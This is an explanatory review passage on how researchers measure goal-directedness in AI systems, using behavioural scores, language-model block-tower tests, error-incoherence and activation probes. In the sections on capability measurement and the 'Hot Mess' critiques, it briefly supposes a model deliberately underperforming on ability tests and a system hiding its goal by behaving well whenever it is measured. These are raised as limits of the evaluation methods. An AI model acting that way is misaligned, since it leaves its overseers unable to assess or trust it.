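Orseau and colleagues say that a simple rule, to turn right when there is a wall in front, explains the triangle that turned at walls without any goal of avoiding them. However, their calculation did not test this comparison, which is a limitation, because avoiding walls was not among the goals they considered. The calculation shows that the triangle was not heading for a balloon, but not how well a goal of avoiding walls would have explained its movement compared with the rule.

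The method gives the random walk a 92% probability of being a device, but neither the agent nor the device explanation fits it well. Guessing, with a probability of 1/4 for each of the four moves, would score 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, which is better than both. Because the method divides all the probability between agents and devices, P(agent) can't show that both explanations have failed, so we also need to compare their scores with the score for guessing.

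### A triangle that changes its mind

In another walk, the triangle headed for one balloon but turned towards the green one before reaching it. When the agent explanation allowed only one goal for the whole walk, the detour looked like a long series of errors. The agent explanation scored 92.14, worse than the device explanation's 64.49, so the triangle seemed to be a device. Orseau and colleagues then allowed the goal to change, with a probability of 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t*. The agent explanation's score fell to 30.30, and the triangle was almost certainly an agent.

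The triangle's moves were the same in both calculations, so an observer who confidently concludes that something has no goal may only have considered too few kinds of goal. People often change their plans partway through, and a test that allowed only one goal would classify many of them as devices.

An explanation that allows unlimited changes of goal would be no better, because giving the triangle a new goal at every step could explain any walk. Assigning a small probability to each change prevents this. In Orseau and colleagues' set-up, with four possible goals, a change at step 20 adds about 4.4 to the score, while guessing a move at random adds about 1.4. It is therefore worth supposing that the goal has changed only if the new goal predicts more than three moves well.

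We can also detect that a system has a goal before we know which one. For part of the walk, the triangle was clearly no longer heading for the magenta balloon, but it could have been heading for any of the other three, which all lay beyond the same corridor. One balloon became much more probable than the others only after the triangle had passed a later turning.

The method is harder to apply outside a small grid. In its most general form, it counts every computer program as a possible device, including a planner that can find the best moves for any goal. Any agent can therefore also be described as a device containing that planner. This description is longer only by a fixed amount, which puts a fixed limit on the evidence for an agent, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for the time they take to compute. But if agents' planning time is not penalised,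 almost everything may look like an agent, so they propose penalising complicated goals more heavily to compensate. There is no neutral way to set these penalties, which fits their view that the distinction depends on the observer. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, also point out that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small grid worlds.

### How much better than guessing?

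*Measuring Goal-Directedness* defines *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) as how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming it has a certain goal than by assuming it is equally likely to choose any of its options.

To calculate this, we need to know what the goal predicts. A perfect pursuer would always take the best option, but a real one may be less reliable. The measure therefore considers every level of success that a system could achieve. For each level, it uses the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and its success. If *n* is the number of options at a decision *D*, then

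MEG = max E[ Σ ( log π(*D*) − log 1/*n* ) ]

Here π is one of these policies, and "max" means we use the one that predicts best. The sum is over all the system's decisions, and E is the average over what the system actually does.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. For a single choice like this, the most random policy goes towards the cheese with probability

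e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

where β measures how strongly the mouse's choices depend on the utility. At β = 0 the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always goes for the cheese. The best fit to this mouse is 0.8, which requires β = ln 2. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

Guessing gives ln ½ ≈ −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always went for the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

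We can interpret the score as the average evidence from each choice. We learn little from one choice by the first mouse, since a mouse wandering at random would go towards the cheese half the time. After ten choices, the evidence typically favours the goal by about 7 to 1, and after 30 by about 300 to 1. But the maximum score rises with the number of decisions and options, so a system can score higher just because its task is larger. Comparing a mouse's score for one turn with a chess program's score for a whole game would make little sense.

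A mouse that went away from the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19. This makes sense if MEG is meant to test whether the mouse's success or failure could be an accident, but it seems odd if MEG is meant to show how much the mouse wants cheese. To tell the two mice apart, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* suggests adding a minus sign for systems that do worse than chance.

A system always scores zero for a goal that it cannot affect, so a zero means that the behaviour provides no evidence of the goal, not that the goal is absent. A hungry mouse in an empty cage gets the same score as a mouse that dislikes cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard point out this ambiguity in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, objecting that if there is no cheese in the grid, wandering about is indistinguishable from looking for cheese. They go too far in concluding that, without further conditions, the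 definition would count any agent as directed towards anything beyond its influence, because the agent would score zero for such goals, as they acknowledge.

Often we don't know what goal to test for. We might suspect that a video recommender is trying to change its users' preferences, but not know in which direction. For such cases, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* considers a family of utility functions and uses the one that best predicts the system's behavior. Xu and Rivera instead ask whether a policy looks more like one that would do well for some randomly chosen reward or like one chosen at random. They trained a classifier to tell the two apart in artificial environments with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was whether the policy stayed in the same state. Policies rated as more goal-directed tended to do this less and to reach more other states. This method may help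 find systems that pursue a goal, but it might miss a system whose goal is to stay put.

### Unwilling or unable?

The mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time may not want it very much, or it may want it badly and have a poor sense of smell. MEG gives both mice the same score. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two possibilities by first measuring what a system is able to do. They define goal-directedness as

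GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance its abilities allow − random performance)

A score of 1 means the system makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated its abilities.

Everitt and colleagues gave language models tasks with simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure any block any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10% of the block's height. Averaging four measurements of a block halves the typical error.

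To find out what a model could do, researchers gave it a separate task of estimating the height of just one block. They then simulated thousands of towers. For each tower, they added errors like the model's to the blocks' true heights and chose the two blocks that seemed tallest.

Suppose there are three blocks, of 6, 8 and 10 cm. The best two-block tower is 18 cm, and choosing two blocks at random gives 16 cm on average. Two models both build towers that average 17.2 cm. The first measures accurately when that is its only task, and the simulation shows that it could have averaged 17.8 cm, so its score is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67. The second measures badly even when it has nothing else to do, and the simulation gives 17.2 cm, so its score is 1. The first model scores lower because it failed to use an ability it had.

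In other tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Sometimes they only had to name the best arrangement, and sometimes they also had to build it while some of their actions went wrong and irrelevant Wikipedia text appeared on the screen. In a combined task, they also had to measure the blocks first.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most fell short of a full score on some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and might have reached a full score within the margin of error. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, and one reading was 11.32 cm, more than any block's true height. It wrote that it should probably measure each block several times,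 but it did not, and it built a poor pair of towers.

Measuring performance alone would have given different results. No model was perfect at planning and building the two equal towers, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very high on goal-directedness because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were excellent at building a given arrangement when that was the whole task, but they did no better than the others when they also had to plan it, so they scored lower.

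The models ranked in roughly the same order on the four main tasks. The order was also similar in a test of how often a model would rebuild a tower that kept falling down, except for the Gemini models. This suggests that the score reflects a lasting feature of each model, at least when it works with simulated blocks. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

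We should be careful about describing this gap as unwillingness, since it could have other causes. Everitt and colleagues checked the transcripts and found that the models nearly always had the right approach to combining the parts of a task, although some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. The researchers also found that worse performance in longer conversations did not explain the drop in measurement.

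The models may also have been pursuing a different goal, which is harder to rule out. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained them to keep answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block 20 times. The test covers only the goal in the instructions, so a system could score low because it has no strong goal or because it is strongly pursuing another.

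The method also relies on a system doing its best when the researchers measure its abilities. If a model deliberately measured blocks badly in the simple task, the simulation would underestimate what it could do, and partial effort in the larger task would look like full effort.

### Do a system's mistakes point the same way?

Errors can also be evidence of a goal. Suppose we give a price-comparison program the same household's details 100 times, and 40 times it recommends a supplier that isn't the cheapest. If it names the same supplier all 40 times, we might suspect that it favours that supplier. If the wrong answers are spread over 15 suppliers, the program is more likely to be unreliable.

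Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure this difference in language models by running each model at least 30 times on the same question. They divide the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ between runs. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

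For programming tasks, the researchers recorded which automatic tests a model's code passed. Suppose two models each pass half of all tests on average. The first passes each test in a random half of its runs. For each test, the squared bias is 0.5² = 0.25 and the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so its error-incoherence is 0.5. The second always passes the same half of the tests and fails the rest, so its variance and error-incoherence are both 0.

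Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, though not every model on every task. The clearest finding was that errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models reason longer partly because questions are harder, so they also compared runs on the same question. Runs with more reasoning than usual had less consistent errors than runs with less, although both groups were about equally accurate.

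Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers interpret this as the models learning the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it steadily.

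Averaging answers makes errors more consistent, because it divides the variance by the number of answers and leaves the bias unchanged. But an agent that acts in the world can rarely do this, because actions such as sending an email can't be averaged.

Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper concludes that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, argues that the experiments do not support this. Error-incoherence is a proportion, so a system that rarely makes mistakes can still have a high score. A model that gives the same answer to every question scores 0, as would a rock, but neither is pursuing a goal. He also objects that the small models in the imitation experiment failed because they lacked ability, not because they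 had a different aim. Everitt and colleagues tried to measure this same distinction.

A reply on the paper's behalf accepted that the original term, "incoherence", had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for AI safety. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, still defended the approach. He expects measured trends in different kinds of error to predict future systems' mistakes better than thought experiments do.

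*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison of short and long runs. For many questions, a short chain of reasoning may justify only one or two answers, while a longer one can make several seem plausible. Longer runs would then produce more varied errors because of the questions, whichever model answered them. Length and inconsistency would still be linked, but the link would be weak evidence about whether the models pursue goals.

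Consistent errors are therefore a reason to look for a wrong goal, but they do not establish one. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high has no goal. One commenter on RobertM's post gives an example in which a wrong goal did produce consistent errors. A program learned to travel to the right in a video game instead of going after a coin, so it kept failing in the same way. The commenter argues that a capable system with the wrong goal should usually fail like this, because it can identify which action serves that goal and has little reason to vary it.

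Another commenter points out that varying your actions is sometimes the best strategy. A good rock-paper-scissors player chooses unpredictably but is still trying to win, so we would have to look for consistency in the player's goal, not in the individual moves. RobertM adds that a system could hide its goal by behaving well whenever someone was measuring it. Its few remaining errors might then be completely random, and repeating the same test would not reveal the goal.

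## Why does one pattern of behaviour fit many goals?

A system's behaviour can leave its goal unclear even if the system is not hiding anything. Any behaviour fits many goals, and the behavioural tests avoid this problem partly by limiting the possible goals. Orseau and colleagues, for example, assumed that the triangle's goal was one of four balloons.

### Goals that fit everything

Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning* try to infer a system's utility function from its behaviour. But a utility function that gives every outcome a score of zero is consistent with any behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell discussed this problem in 2000, when the field was new, and *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) repeats the point.

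*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) shows that accepting a goal only if it makes one course of action better than all the others rules out far fewer goals than one might hope.

What a system does depends on both its goals and its beliefs, so it helps to look at them together. Suppose a hotel's delivery robot turns left out of the lift. It may be going to room 12, which its map correctly shows on the left. Or it may be going to room 30, which is on the right but which its faulty map shows on the left.

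McGregor and colleagues therefore combine the goal and the believed environment in a single object, which they call a *teleo-environment*. At each step, this imaginary world takes in the system's action and returns what the system senses next. It also produces a signal for success or no success, which the system does not receive. An observer may attribute this combination of goal and beliefs to the system if no other policy would be more likely to succeed at least once in the imaginary world. That world need not resemble the real one, since a system can be wrong about its surroundings.

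Every system has at least one description of this kind. For example, if success is impossible, all policies are equally good. A description is more informative when only one policy is best, because it then specifies the system's behaviour completely. McGregor and colleagues prove that a system has such a description if and only if it is deterministic.

If a machine tosses a fair coin to choose between left and right, its probability of success is the average of the probabilities for going left and going right. An average can't be higher than both numbers, so at least one of the two fixed choices does at least as well as the coin.

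Every deterministic system has a goal for which its behaviour is the only best policy. Take a thermostat that switches the heating on below 19 degrees, in a world where any temperature can come up. Suppose that success has a probability of one half after each step as long as the thermostat has always followed its rule, and that breaking the rule makes any later success impossible. A thermostat that follows the rule forever will succeed with probability 1, while one that breaks it after two steps has a probability of only 3/4, so following the rule is the only best policy. In effect, the thermostat's goal is to do exactly what it does, and one could attribute the same kind of goal to a vending machine.

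Limited memory changes the result for random systems. Suppose a driver wants to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether she has already passed one. If she always turns off, she takes the first exit, and if she never does, she misses both. If she turns off with probability *p* at each exit, she takes the second with probability (1 − *p*)*p*, which is highest, at 1/4, when *p* is one half. Tossing a fair coin at each exit is therefore the single best policy for a driver without this memory. McGregor and colleagues use a version of this puzzle to show that a goal can sometimes specify random behaviour, if we also know the system's limitations.

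Goals and beliefs can also be hard to separate in more natural cases. Suppose a castaway lights a fire when a ship passes, and there is a 90% chance that the crew saw it. If they did, help is coming and nothing else he does will matter, so he should plan for the case where they did not. One observer could say he is convinced that nobody saw the fire. Another could say he thinks somebody probably did, but knows that his actions matter only if nobody did. Both would predict the same behaviour. McGregor and colleagues prove more generally that a system whose goal is to succeed at least once should always act as if it had not yet succeeded, and that an observer can explain this through either its beliefs or its goal.

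In a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), McGregor and colleagues question whether Orseau and colleagues' way of distinguishing agents from other systems can work even in principle. McGregor and colleagues' theorem shows that finding a goal that exactly fits a system's behaviour is no evidence that the system is an agent. But Orseau and colleagues also consider how complicated the goal is. The thermostat's goal of following its rule has to include the rule, so it is no simpler than a description of the thermostat as a device. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't be used to judge which descriptions are better, and they doubt that this trivial description would often be useful.

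### A maximiser, a minimiser and a rule

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that we could not work out a system's goal even if we knew its surroundings and exactly what it would do in every situation. They are mainly interested in people, who often fail to do what would best serve their goals. A person's behaviour therefore depends on both a utility function *R* and a *planner*, which is the way the person turns *R* into actions, including all their biases and mistakes.

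Consider a robot lawnmower that always turns away at the edge of a flower bed. Three different combinations of planner and utility function explain this equally well:

| Description | Score for turning away | Score for driving on | How the mower chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser of *R* | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest score |
| Minimiser of −*R* | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest score |
| Rule with no goal | 0 | 0 | Turns away whatever the scores |

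In the first description, the mower wants to spare the flowers and is good at it. In the second, it wants to destroy them but always does the opposite of what it wants. In the third, it has no preference. Watching the mower in other gardens will not show which description is right, because all three predict the same behaviour there too. Any utility function is consistent with the mower's behaviour if we combine it with a planner that ignores the function's scores and always turns away from the flowers.

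Not knowing how good the planner is creates a worse ambiguity than two others that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Doubling every score, or adding 5 to all of them, is harmless because it changes the utility function but not which outcomes the system prefers. Two different goals may also recommend the same actions in one environment, but if we know the system always acts optimally, we can tell the goals apart by watching it in enough other environments. When we do not know how good the planner is, more environments may not help.

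The ambiguity matters if someone wants to act on the system's behalf. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* notes that when two theories always make the same predictions, it makes no practical difference which we use to predict. But if we decided to help the mower get what it wants, we would protect the flowers under the first description and dig them up under the second. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to a machine that serves a person without knowing that person's utility function. Whatever the machine does, there is some utility function for which its loss is at least half the greatest possible loss.

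### Why the simplest pair may be the wrong one

Orseau and colleagues favour simpler explanations by giving shorter descriptions more weight. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that favouring simplicity would not solve the problem, for the following reasons.

A planner and a utility function together determine what the system does. We can therefore recover the behaviour from any pair with one short extra instruction, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. We also need only a few extra instructions to turn that description into a pair like those in the table. For example, we can give a score of 1 to whatever the system actually does and 0 to everything else, then add a planner that picks the action with the highest score. Such pairs are therefore always among the simplest that fit the behaviour.

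By contrast, a sensible account of a person has to distinguish their aims from their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Suppose, using invented figures, that the sensible pair takes 1,100 bits to describe and the trivial one 1,010. The sensible pair would then start with about 10²⁷ times less weight, and no observation could change this ratio because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

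This part of the argument is less secure, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. They support it with evidence that judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, between people and even within one person, so an account of someone's mistakes seems to need information that their behaviour does not contain. The conjecture is less of a problem for a machine with a simple design. "Search for the move most likely to win" may be close to the shortest description of a chess program's play. If so, the sensible pair is about as simple as the trivial ones.

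But even for the chess program, we can't reliably use simplicity to tell whether it is trying to win or trying to lose and always failing. We can turn any pair of planner and utility function into its opposite by reversing the sign of both, which takes only a few bits. Which pair has the shorter description may depend on the programming language.

The choice of language affects the argument. One could invent a language that expresses the sensible pair with a single symbol and needs millions for every other pair. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that simple operations, such as reversing a sign, have short descriptions. They also consider penalising pairs that take a long time to compute, but the rule with no goal takes about as long to compute as the behaviour itself. Another suggestion is to require the planner and the utility function to be about equally complicated.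 That would exclude the simplest trivial pairs, but it would still allow a pair that uses a fixed rule in some situations and a made-up utility function in the others.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need assumptions about what people are likely to want and how rational they are. People routinely judge each other's aims, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. For other systems, we may be able to justify an assumption by looking at where the system came from. If the lawnmower's makers kept adjusting it until it stopped damaging flowers, it would be strange to say that it is trying to destroy flowers and failing.

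### Does Alice want money or love?

Behaviour can be ambiguous even if we assume someone is rational. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house of kings and tens, and can only lose if Bob has the other two tens. This is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice matches his bet instead of folding.

If Alice wants money, this makes sense because her cards will probably win. But she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win a large pot, and his confidence may have persuaded her that he has the tens. These goals are opposites, but unlike the mower that always fails, Alice is acting sensibly under both explanations, because she has a different belief about Bob's cards in each.

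We could tell these explanations apart by letting Alice see Bob's cards. If his hand was weak, she would match his bet if she wanted money and fold if she wanted him to win. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we would still be making assumptions about Alice, such as that she isn't trying to do the opposite of what she wants. If Alice were a computer program, we might also look at whether it calculates its chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour.

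### Where does the system end?

Abel and colleagues argue that we can't say whether a system has agency without making several choices, which together they call a *reference frame*. They start from a common definition, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. In their view, each of these conditions depends on a choice that the system itself doesn't determine.

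The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick in a person's hand, which we might count as part of the person or part of their surroundings, depending on what they are doing. We can also treat a program's random number generator as inside or outside the program. This choice affects McGregor and colleagues' theorem. If a machine tosses a coin to choose its direction and we count the coin as part of the machine, the machine behaves randomly, so no goal can specify its behaviour unless we add limits such as the driver's. If we count the coin as part of the surroundings, the machine follows a fixed rule, such as "left on heads", and there is always a goal that specifies this rule.

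Whether a system is the source of its actions can depend on which causes we include. We would usually say that a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, not that the wall falls by itself. Kenton and colleagues' test likewise depends on which variables the model includes. Whether a system adapts depends on what we count as a change. A thermostat does different things in cold and warm rooms but always follows the same rule, so it adapts if we count any change in behaviour, but not if we require a change of rule.

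Goals are perhaps the hardest case. Abel and colleagues point out that we could say a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of setting it to 20, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone it is a rock. To exclude such goals, we need a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical, and have not yet formally defined a reference frame or proved their claim. Some of their examples are also less troubling than others. If we move the boundary to include the stick, we are describing a different system, so a different answer isn't surprising. A household and one of its members can have different incomes without income being a matter of opinion. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that their argument does not depend on the boundary alone.

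### Mice, stones and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard give several examples of how hard it can be to identify a goal from behaviour. Besides the mouse in a grid with no cheese, they imagine a stone that craves cheese but cannot move. In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse will fall into it whichever way it goes. A mouse that wanted to reach the black hole would behave no differently from one that moved at random.

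*Measuring Goal-Directedness* gives a score of zero to goals that a system can't affect, but Rajcic and Søgaard say it is less clear whether this covers the black hole, since that depends on how one models the mouse's choices. These cases show only that some tests are uninformative. A different test could put cheese in the grid or give the mouse a way to avoid the black hole. The stone, however, can't respond to any test, and we have no reason to suppose that it has a goal.

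*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* uses an example of two mice to illustrate a different problem. Suppose the mice are competing for a piece of cheese, and one sees the other walk away from it. The second mouse may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be trying to mislead the first. To work out which, the first mouse has to consider what the second expects it to do, which depends on what the second thinks the first is thinking. An observer has the same difficulty, and also needs to know whether the mice are competing at all. Methods for solving such problems exist, but the amount of calculation they need grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The paper concludes that measures designed for a single agent may fail when agents influence each other.

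It is also unclear how specific a goal is. A mouse that goes towards a piece of cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. It may want to eat the cheese now, save it for later or keep other mice from having it. We can always add another condition to a goal, so no experiment could distinguish between all the possibilities. But we often don't need to distinguish between them all. Someone baiting a mousetrap with cheddar needs to know whether the mouse will go for cheddar, but not whether it would also go for mozzarella.

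### Which goals can an experiment rule out?

Several replies each deal with some of these problems. One is to require that a goal make predictions that could turn out to be wrong. This excludes the utility function that scores everything zero, because that function allows any behaviour. It does not exclude the thermostat's goal of doing exactly what it does, which makes very precise predictions. To exclude that as well, we can require that the description of the goal be shorter than a list of what the system does, as in Dennett's test for a real pattern.

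Another reply is to compare the goal with a *null model*, which describes how we would expect the system to behave if it had no goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* uses random choice as the null model, while Orseau and colleagues use a range of devices. The comparison can show that a system does something the null model does not explain, but the result depends on which null model is used. The lawnmower does much better than chance at avoiding flowers, but no better than a device that turns at the edge of a flower bed. The comparison also cannot distinguish a maximiser of *R* from a minimiser of −*R*, since both predict the same behaviour.

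We can also choose environments where rival goals lead to different actions, such as a hand of poker in which Alice can see Bob's cards. This is often the most useful response because it lets us test a disagreement about goals by experiment. However, we have to think of the rival goals first, and we can't always create the right environment. If two descriptions predict the same actions in every environment, no such experiment can distinguish them.

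*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) proposes a further requirement for an observer who knows a system's internal states. The beliefs we attribute to the system must change correctly when it receives new information, and its actions must be the best ones given those beliefs. This means we can't invent new beliefs at each moment to explain whatever the system has just done. However, the beliefs we attribute to it can meet this requirement and still be false.

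Finally, we can judge a description by how well it predicts what happens after a new intervention, much as Dennett's defenders would. But predictions from past behaviour have limits. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent acts on an internal model of the world, and derive bounds on what an observer can infer about its behaviour in a new environment. These bounds are a theoretical limit on prediction for any observer who has only behavioural data.

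We could even tell the maximiser from the minimiser by intervening inside the system. Suppose the lawnmower has one component that stores the scores and another that chooses between actions. If we replaced the second component with one that always picks the action with the highest score, the maximiser would keep avoiding the flowers, but the minimiser would drive into the flower bed. If the mower has no such components, perhaps neither description is true.

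### Does dependence on a frame make goals arbitrary?

A claim about a goal can depend on a frame without being arbitrary. A passenger seated on a moving train has a speed of zero relative to the train and perhaps 200 kilometres an hour relative to the track. We have to choose a frame before we can give the speed, but after that our measurement can be right or wrong. Similarly, once we have chosen a system's boundary, the goals to consider and the null model, we can't also choose which goal best predicts the system's behaviour.

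The comparison is imperfect because physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and nobody has such rules for goals. We can still have reasons to prefer one frame. Abel and colleagues suggest that we could choose frames by how well they help us predict or explain a system, which is close to Dennett's view. The choice also depends on our purpose. We might treat a delivery robot and its map separately to find out why the robot entered the wrong room, but we would treat them as one system to decide whether to let the robot into the building.

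Some claims about goals also depend less on the frame than others. "It is trying to win" predicts a chess program's moves better than random play or any short list of reactions does, whether or not we count the random number generator as part of the system. For a thermostat, small changes in what we count as a goal or an adaptation can change whether we say it has a goal. An observer can check how much a conclusion depends on the frame by trying several reasonable frames. If the conclusion keeps changing, people may agree about everything the system does and still disagree about whether it has a goal.

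## Can evidence from inside a system show what it is after?

Two systems can behave alike and still work differently inside. As long as the cheapest supplier also pays the highest commission, the price-comparison program's recommendations do not show whether it aims for low prices or high commissions. An engineer could find out by reading its code.

Nobody can read a neural network this directly. A network turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic, and training sets the numbers, or *weights*, that the arithmetic uses. The results it calculates along the way are its *activations*, and no programmer has labelled them. Researchers have to work out what information the activations represent, and then whether that information affects the network's output. Finding the information doesn't show that it has an effect. If the price-comparison program calculated commissions only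 to print the owner's invoices, an engineer could still find them in its memory, even though they had no effect on its recommendations.

### Reading and editing activations

A *probe* is a small program that learns to read one kind of fact from a network's activations. Suppose researchers want to know whether a maze-running network represents the direction of the exit. They run it through thousands of mazes, record its activations at each step, and label each record with the true direction. The simplest kind, a linear probe, then learns to give each direction *k* a score

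*l*ₖ = **w**ₖ · **g**

where **g** is the list of activations and **w**ₖ is a list of weights for that direction. The dot means that the probe multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. It picks the direction with the highest score. If it is usually right in new mazes, the activations contain the direction in a form that simple arithmetic can extract.

A probe can also succeed because the probe itself has learned to solve the maze. Researchers guard against this by keeping the probe small and training a second probe on the network's raw input. If the second probe does just as well, the first probe's success is no evidence that the network has worked out anything about the maze.

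To test whether the network uses the information, researchers can edit the activations so that the probe's output changes from "left" to "right". If the representation drives behaviour, the network should turn right. A random edit of the same size should rarely have this effect. Without that comparison, researchers can't rule out that the network changed course only because the edit disrupted it.

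### Changing a plan in a Sokoban player

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) applied both methods to a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A careless push can make a level unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. The network was trained for 250 million moves, with no built-in planning procedure or model of the game. Earlier research had found that networks of this type play better with extra time to compute, which suggests planning, but other processes might produce the same improvement.

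The researchers trained probes to read two facts about each square of the 8 × 8 board: the direction, if any, from which the player would next step onto it, and the direction, if any, in which the player would next push a box off it. These facts depend on what the network later does, so nobody can label them until the game is over. The main probes had only 160 adjustable numbers and used the activations for a single square, yet they did far better than probes that used the raw board.

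Together, the readings for all the squares formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew over successive rounds of computation, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels the network started on an obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one when the first turned out to be impossible. When Bush and colleagues made the network wait five steps before it moved, the routes they read from it predicted what it did next more accurately.

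They then built 200 levels in which the player could walk a short or a long way round, and another 200 in which it could push a box by a short or a long route. The network normally took the short one. To change its plan, the researchers added the probe's own weights for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route:

**g**′ = **g** + **w**(never)

They also added the weights for the direction that would start the player or box on the long route. In the walking levels, the network then took the long route in 90% to 99% of trials, depending on which layer they edited. Random edits of similar size worked in 28% to 34%. In the box-pushing levels, the real edits worked in 56% to 81% of trials and the random ones in 4% to 32%. Some random edits worked far more often than others, so the clearest comparison is for boxes in the third layer, where the real edits worked in 81% of trials and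 the random ones in 4%.

A trial counted as a success only if the network solved the level by the long route. The edits therefore changed how the network got the boxes to the targets without stopping it from getting them there. We would expect this if the route was a means and the boxes' arrival was the goal, although the probes detected the plan rather than the goal.

### A language model in a maze

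*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines behavioural tests with probes in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model with public weights. The model received a text map of a grid showing walls, its own position and a goal square. It had to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, choosing one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from open grids to mazes with only one path between any two points. For each of the 30 combinations of size and wall density, the researchers made ten grids and ran the model ten times on each.

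On average, 97% of the model's moves lay on a shortest path in the smallest grids, and 79% did in the largest. Every move did in open grids, but only 67% did in full mazes. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than following a habit such as usually moving right.

The model did respond to a key it didn't need. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. In other grids, where one of two equally short paths had a key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from texts about games that keys mean progress. The instructions may also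 have contributed, because they explained how keys and doors work even when there was no door.

The researchers next trained a probe to read the type of each square (wall, open space, model or goal) from activations recorded just before the model began its written reasoning. A linear probe identified only 39% of squares correctly in the 11 × 11 grids. A probe with an extra layer, which can combine activations in more complicated ways, reached 76%. It tended to mark several neighbouring squares as the goal, but even in the largest grids its best guess was on average less than two steps from the true position.

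We can use the map that a probe reads from the model to check whether a wrong move was sensible given what the model represented, just as a hotel robot's wrong turn can be sensible given a faulty map. Averaged over the grid sizes, 58% of the model's wrong moves were best moves according to the probe's map.

Chance would explain some of this, since two of the four moves are often equally good when the goal lies diagonally across open ground. The share was highest, at 88%, in fairly open grids and lowest, at 37%, in full mazes. The map also predicted the model's moves less well than the true grid did. About 83% of the moves were best moves on the map, compared with 87% on the grid. A faithful record of what the model acted on should have done better. Arghal and colleagues think the blur caused this, because they had to pick a single square for the goal. When they allowed several candidate squares,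 the maps fitted more moves than the true grid did, but extra candidates also give any move more chances to fit.

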